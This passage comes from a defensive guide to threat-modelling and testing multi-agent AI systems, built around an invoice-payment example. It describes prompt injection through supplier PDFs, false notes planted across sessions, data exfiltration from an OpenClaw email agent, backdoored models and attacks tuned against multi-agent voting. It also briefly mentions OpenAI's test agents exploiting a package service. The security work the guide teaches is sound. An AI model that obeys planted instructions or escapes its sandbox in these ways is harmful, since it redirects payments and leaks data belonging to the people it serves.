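The other main criticism concerns the organisations that agents break into. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves these organisations dangerously exposed. Practice 8 covers coordination with affected parties and practice 2 includes a channel for receiving their reports, but both are voluntary steps for the company whose agents caused the harm. If that company hasn't noticed the incident, or is slow to admit it, the victim has to manage alone, as Hugging Face did at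 first.

A self-assessment from SANS, a security training organisation, comes closer to what a victim needs. A company can use it to check whether its response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. The company can also check whether it could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering.

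Responsibilities are unsettled even between companies that have a contract. NIST lists the division of duties among model developers, deployers and users as another subject for future work, along with an update to its general incident response guide. Until that work is done, the invoice company should have its model vendor agree in writing to report incidents promptly and keep the logs an investigation would need.

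## Reviewing an AI workflow from design to data supply

The invoice company could have discovered before any incident that no agent checked the warehouse's records. Finding gaps like this requires reviewing the whole workflow, including the handoffs, which often have no obvious owner. The core of such a review is threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could fail or be attacked. Many companies seem to skip it. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that developers already run agents in production without threat models.

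### The review in eight steps

1. **State what must be protected.** The people who run the business write down the harms they can't accept, such as "money goes to an account that isn't on file", and rate each one as low, moderate or high.
2. **Draw the data flows.** The diagram shows every agent, tool, data store and person, with an arrow for everything that passes between them. The team should work from live settings and logs as well as memory, because people forget supporting services like the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited.
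3. **Mark the trust boundaries.** The team draws a line across every arrow whose two ends deserve different levels of trust. A message between two of the company's own agents gets a line if the sender has read outside text.
4. **List the threats at each boundary.** These include honest mistakes by an agent as well as attacks.
5. **Assign a control and an owner.** The owner is a named person with the authority to change the control. "The AI team" is not an owner.
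6. **Test the controls.** The tests start where an attacker would start and look for the harms from the first step.
7. **Record the remaining risk.** The record describes what can still go wrong, who accepted that risk and when the acceptance expires.
8. **Set the triggers for a new review.** These are the changes that make the old results unreliable.

A change of model should trigger a new review. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) notes that vendors often update models, tools and prompts after deployment, which can invalidate earlier tests. Other triggers are a new tool, agent or data source, a wider permission, an incident or near-miss, and a published attack on a control the company uses. The company should also set a date for the next review, since a vendor may change something without telling anyone. After a small change, the team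 can limit the new review to the paths that pass through the changed part.

### Working backwards from the harm

Starting with the harm makes it easier to see whether a control helps. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's general risk assessment guide for agents. A team using it lists the possible harms, then draws an attack tree for each, with the harm at the top, the objectives an attacker must achieve below it, and the possible routes to each objective at the bottom.

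The team rates the likelihood of each route, taking existing controls into account. An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective but has to achieve all the objectives, so the hardest objective sets the overall likelihood:

likelihood of an objective = highest likelihood among its routes

likelihood of the harm = lowest likelihood among its objectives

risk = likelihood of the harm × impact

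In one example, a developer uses the assistant OpenClaw to answer customer emails. A malicious customer wants other customers' records, and has to manipulate the agent and then get the data out. The impact is 3 on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Controls | Likelihood of manipulating the agent | Likelihood of getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 3 | 3 | 9 (very high) |
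| Sandbox without network access | 3 | 3 | 9 (very high) |
| Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and removal of suspicious links from replies | 3 | 1 | 3 (moderate) |

The sandbox did not change the score because the data could still get out by two routes. The sandbox stopped the agent's programs from contacting outside addresses, but the messaging tool ran outside it, and the developer's chat app automatically fetched images from addresses in the agent's replies. The likelihood of manipulation stayed at 3 because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

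Another case involves no attacker. A developer makes a routine request, and the agent corrupts the bookings by writing a database update without the condition that should limit it to certain records. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the risk score from 6 to 3.

The scores are expert judgements, so two teams could score the same system differently. Van hamme and colleagues warn that the formula may underestimate the risk when an attacker has several moderately likely routes, so they recommend counting the open routes as well. They have demonstrated the method only on a single agent. A team with several agents would have to add each handoff to the tree as a possible route.

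Severity ratings from a public catalogue are a poor substitute for this work because a threat's severity depends on the deployment. In one example from *LLM in the Middle* (2025), an attacker wastes a system's computing budget. The paper scores this threat higher in a deployment where the attacker needs no special access than in one where the attacker needs extensive access.

### STRIDE and MAESTRO

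Two methods can help a team list threats in the fourth step. The first, STRIDE, is a list of six types of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a team checks every element of the data-flow diagram for each of the six.

| Type | Meaning | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
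| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A program poses as the coordinator and requests a payment |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone edits the file of approved accounts |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | A clerk denies requesting a payment, and the log shows only a shared login |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong party | An error message to a supplier contains database records |
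| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of emails uses up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | A clerk avoids the €5,000 limit by asking the payments agent |

MAESTRO is a newer method designed for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides a system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

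1. Foundation models
2. Data operations, including retrieval indexes
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests and monitoring
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, applications and other agents

The team reviews each layer and then looks for threats that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4) and uses that access to poison the agent's stored data (layer 2), which corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1).

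STRIDE can miss threats in which every connection works properly. Suppose a genuine supplier sends a PDF containing a planted instruction. The sender is real and nobody altered the file in transit, so a team may rule out spoofing and tampering. The team could classify the result as elevation of privilege, but would probably think of it only if it already knew about prompt injection. STRIDE also doesn't direct attention to training data or evaluation results, which may not appear on the diagram. MAESTRO lists threats to both.

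MAESTRO can miss ordinary faults at individual connections. Its lists include impersonation and repudiation, but mostly as problems of the agent ecosystem. A team that works only by layer could overlook a missing identity check between the runtime and the supplier database, whereas STRIDE requires the team to consider that connection. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, similarly recommends STRIDE for the wider view of people and trust boundaries and MAESTRO for the details of the AI system.

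Bishop Fox applies both methods to an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved vendors and travellers' profiles in an internal database. STRIDE is enough there, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. A later version can contact airlines and read company policies, and MAESTRO reveals threats such as a poisoned policy document or an airline response containing an instruction to skip approval. Bishop Fox also describes an attack in which an airline moves part of the fare into fees so that an expensive flight looks cheapest, which requires no planted instruction.

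The layers overlap. Bishop Fox discusses excessive permissions under layer 6 in one example and layer 4 in another. The overlap does little harm if the team records the problem once and assigns it an owner.

Other researchers have extended both methods. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) adds threats that OWASP's guide, which builds on MAESTRO, leaves out or only partly covers. For example, an agent may confuse messages from several agents with different roles, or one agent's invented fact may spread through the system. A company that plans to connect its agents to a supplier's can find a worked example of applying MAESTRO to A2A in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025).

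The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains and gives more prominence to identity, monitoring and governance. Most existing guides and examples still use the original seven layers.

### Questions and evidence for each stage

The diagram shows a system at one moment, but many weaknesses enter earlier or later in its life, so the team should also ask about each stage.

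| Stage | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Which outside text can influence each important action? | A diagram that traces every such path |
| Design | Which limits hold if an attacker controls the model? | Logs of the software refusing forbidden calls |
| Model choice and training | Where did this copy of the model come from? | A verified signature and a record of any conversion |
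| Model choice and training | What else did fine-tuning change? | Results on the same tests before and after |
| Data supply | Who can add or change documents, records and notes? | Current access lists from the live systems |
| Data supply | Can the company remove a document and everything derived from it? | The result of a drill with a test document |
| Building | Which outside components does the system run? | An automatically generated list with versions and hashes |
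| Building | Who checked the latest change to each prompt? | A review record that names a second person |
| Deployment | What can each agent's credentials do? | The actual permissions, and failed attempts to exceed them |
| Deployment | What can the code runner contact? | A connection test from inside the sandbox |
| Operation | How quickly can staff stop the agents and revoke their access? | The times from the latest drill |
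| Operation | What has changed since the last review? | Version records and notices from vendors |

A written policy is weak evidence for most of these questions because it only describes what should happen. Settings from the live system are better evidence, and a failed attempt to break the rule is better still.

Advice on deploying AI securely, published by US agencies and their partners in April 2024, supports several of these questions. According to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues, it recommends penetration tests by outsiders, log backups that nobody can alter, automatic return to the last working version, and a full evaluation before an updated model goes live.

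### The review applied to the invoice system

The controls in the table are those described in earlier sections, apart from the rule against paying one invoice twice.

| Stage | Threat | Classical control | AI-specific control | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Text in a PDF changes the account that receives a payment | The bank tool pays only accounts on file | Labels mark the PDF's account number as untrusted | Send invoices with altered account numbers and count wrong transfers | Staff may put a thief's account on file |
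| Design | Two agents confirm a false delivery from one email | The bank tool requires a warehouse record | The software counts confirmations with one origin as one | Send invoices for goods that never arrived | The warehouse record may be wrong |
| Model choice and training | The reader's model has a backdoor | Staff verify signatures and use a fixed version | A monitor checks tool calls | Run old invoices and known attacks on each new version | No test may contain the trigger |
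| Data supply | A false contract amendment raises a price | Both parties sign, and staff approve it | Each indexed passage keeps its source and date | Submit a false amendment to a test index | Staff may approve a false document |
| Building | A tool description changes after approval | Staff pin the server's version | The runtime compares the description's hash | Change one word in a test copy | A hosted server may run new code behind the same description |
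| Deployment | The reader's credentials work at the bank | Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions | Tokens carry the limits of the task | Try the reader's credentials on a test copy of the bank tool | A thief may use a valid token before it expires |
| Deployment | The analyst's code sends contracts to an outsider | The code runs in a small virtual machine without a network | The runtime accepts only a yes or no from the code | Try to reach every internal and outside service | The virtual machine may have an unknown flaw |
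| Operation | The payments agent repeats a request after a connection error and pays twice | The bank tool accepts one payment per invoice number | The runtime limits repeated tool calls | Break the connection during a test payment | A supplier may bill the same goods under two numbers |
| Operation | A planted note influences later payments | Staff keep older backups | Notes carry labels, and traces link them to their sources | Plant a false note and try to remove all its effects | Nobody may notice until the clean backups have expired |

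Each row also needs an owner. For example, the head of accounts could own the rule about warehouse records, and the engineer who runs the bank tool could own the payment limits. Even if a vendor operates a control, someone inside the company has to own the risk and check that the control works.

In several rows, the remaining risk depends on staff or on records that the company trusts, so better models won't remove it. The managers responsible for those staff and records should therefore decide whether to accept the risk.

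### A gap between two sound components

Suppose the company gives the reader a new tool that updates suppliers' phone numbers from their email signatures. The tool can't change anything else, so a review of the reader rates it as low risk.

A separate review of the payment process also finds no problem, because staff call the supplier on the number already on file before changing an account.

Together, the two make the safeguard ineffective, because the phone number on file now comes from the supplier's email. A thief who controls the mailbox can also influence whom the staff call. The staff may then approve the thief's account, and the bank tool will treat it as trusted.

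A team that worked backwards from a payment to the wrong account would find this path. The payment depends on the account record, which depends on the phone call, which depends on the number on file, which depends on an email. The company can fix this by keeping a separate phone number for verification that only staff can change, and only from a source other than email.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes the general problem as harm arising from a combination of authorised actions. It also presents a proof that a control in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes the layers have separate trust boundaries, which real systems may not have, but the practical advice is sound. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) likewise found that attacks cross layers, but researchers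 mostly design defences for one layer at a time.

### How to test the system

A test of the false account number should cover the whole path, starting with an email and ending with a count of transfers to the wrong account. Testing single prompts still helps find the step that failed.

Some attack paths take weeks, so the team should plant a false note, end the session and check whether the note affects an invoice in a later session. The company will probably have to write this test itself, since the same survey covered 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. One person classified the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain.

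All of this should happen on a separate copy of the system with a simulated bank and no live credentials. OpenAI's experience with its hacking test is a good reason to isolate the copy properly.

**Adaptive attackers.** *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) provides a useful model for this part of the review. The paper considers systems in which several agents answer the same question, a manager combines their answers, and an attacker controls some of the agents. The experiments varied whether the attacker knew the other agents' answers, the rule for combining them and the manager's model. Attacks tuned to the system worked better than all the standard attacks tested, and succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing rules for combining answers.

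Wang and colleagues then tailored the attack to their new rule. The rule withstood it, and they checked that the rule left the system about as useful when it wasn't under attack. The rule relies on most agents in a group being honest, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the majority.

The invoice company could run its tests twice, first simulating an attacker who knows only the invoice email address, then one who knows the whole design. If a defence stops only the first attacker, it depends on secrecy, and a former employee could defeat it.

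**Repeated runs.** An agent can take different steps each time it processes the same invoice, so a test can't require one correct sequence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers pass rates over many runs, conditions that every run must satisfy, and comparisons of traces between versions. A 97% pass rate may be fine for reading invoices correctly, but the rule that no transfer goes to an account that isn't on file should hold in every run. Comparing traces can reveal that a new model skips a check the previous one performed, even if the payments are still correct.

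The tests should mix attacks with legitimate invoices, including difficult cases such as an invoice from a supplier that really has changed banks. The team should report how many legitimate invoices the system paid correctly, how many it blocked and how often it asked for approval.

**A comparison without the link.** To find out whether a connection between agents causes a problem, the team can remove that connection and keep everything else the same. Suppose the team sends 200 invoices for undelivered goods through the invoice system before it has added the rule about warehouse records, and the system pays 24 of them (12%). The team then blocks the analyst's access to the shared notes and repeats the test, and the system pays 6 (3%). An approximate 95% range for the difference is

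(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = 9 ± 5.1 percentage points

The notes therefore probably cause much of the problem. With only 25 invoices in each test, the same rates would give about three payments in one test and one in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team should also check how many honest invoices the system handles without the notes, because the analyst may need the notes.

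In a broader comparison, *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) used 120 attack scenarios in each of seven areas of risk and found that multi-agent designs made privacy and behaviour problems worse. This result is a good reason to test the links in the company's own system, but it doesn't show which link causes such problems there.

### How much the published frameworks cover

No published framework covers everything in such a review. In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared sixteen security and governance frameworks in four stages:

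1. They wrote a detailed technical description of multi-agent systems.
2. They had a generative AI model suggest threats specific to such systems, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A practitioner with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them.
3. They planned a literature search for each threat.
4. They began those searches, which were still under way when they published.

The comparison organises the threats into 193 items in nine categories and scores each framework on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy. A framework "covers" an item if it scores at least 2.

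| Framework | Items covered | Items with a direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, from two Amazon Web Services authors | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques | 52.8% | 9.8% |

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covered 48.7% of the 193 items, and the lowest-scoring framework covered 6.2%. The number of items with direct remedies is more useful for choosing controls, and even OWASP's framework offered direct remedies for only 28.

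The best choice depends partly on the lifecycle stage. OWASP's framework scored highest for design, with an average of 2.05, and the Defense Department's toolkit scored highest for development, with 1.93. The two scored almost the same for operation, at 1.64 and 1.65. A company could reasonably start with OWASP's framework and use the toolkit for development and testing.

The largest gap was in threats that arise because agents behave differently from run to run, which scored an average of 1.23 across all frameworks. Data leakage averaged 1.34 and the exploitation of trust between agents averaged 1.37. The first gap is a practical problem for testing, since a team that follows a framework may never learn how many runs it needs.

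The percentages are less precise than they look. AI suggested the threats, and the total depends on how finely the researchers divided each category. For example, run-to-run variation has 34 items, but injection, which is among the best-documented attacks on agents, has only seven. Five items aren't covered by any framework, but one is a catch-all for "other" risks and three concern specialised planning methods that the invoice system doesn't use.

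The abstract also wrongly states that no framework covers the majority of any category. One framework covers 65.3% of all items, so it must cover most items in at least one category.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST's most relevant project, a set of control overlays for AI, is unfinished. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency plans overlays for five uses of AI, including multi-agent systems. By late October 2026, it had posted a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no multi-agent overlay. Until that overlay appears, a company has to select and adapt controls from the general catalogue itself.

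The new edition of NIST's attack taxonomy is further along. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft on 9 November 2026, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agent systems and how to mitigate them, and includes a new index of these attacks. It should help teams use the same names for threats in the fourth step, although the names may change before the final version. Teams will still have to work out which threats matter most in their own systems.

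SP 800-218A, a profile of secure development practices for generative AI, is already available. NIST says the profile identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and describes good practices for protecting them. It's most useful to organisations that build or train models, but the invoice company could ask its model vendor which of the practices the vendor follows. NIST also intends to map these practices to the controls in SP 800-53, which would make the two easier to combine.

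### Do checklists reward paperwork?

A common objection to reviews like this is that a team can fill in every row without making the system safer. Auditors can easily confirm that a document exists, but testing whether a control works takes more time and skill. Teams under pressure may therefore put their effort into the documents.

Some evidence supports this. In the OpenClaw example, a team could have ticked "sandbox" and recorded an improvement even though the risk score hadn't changed. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) says NIST's risk framework and similar UK guidance are useful for setting expectations but mainly normative, meaning they describe good practice more than they specify how to assess it.

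An audit against the EU AI Act or the ISO 42001 standard is only a partial check of an agent system. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) found that every binding framework it examined was completed before agents became common or while they were emerging. The company would therefore need to add a source such as OWASP's lists.

On the other hand, checklists can catch many of the failures in agent systems, such as servers without authentication, credentials shared by many agents and old keys that still work. These are easy to check for, and a competent engineer would recognise them without a framework, but may never look without a reminder.

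There seems to be no study that compares companies with and without such reviews, so it's hard to say how much they reduce losses. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of 66 studies and 11 benchmarks, concludes that lists of threats need to be accompanied by systematic evaluation. The lack of evidence is therefore a much stronger objection to checklists that accept a policy document as proof than to those in which each row requires a test that the system could fail.

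The invoice company can apply this by marking a row complete only after someone has tried to break the control and recorded the result, including any failures. If every control passes its first test, managers should ask whether the tests were hard enough.

The company can also automate some of the work by moving threat models into the pipeline that builds and releases software, as Leath and Huang propose. If a developer then gave the reader a tool for updating phone numbers, the change would automatically trigger tests of the payment path, and nobody would have to remember that the two were connected.
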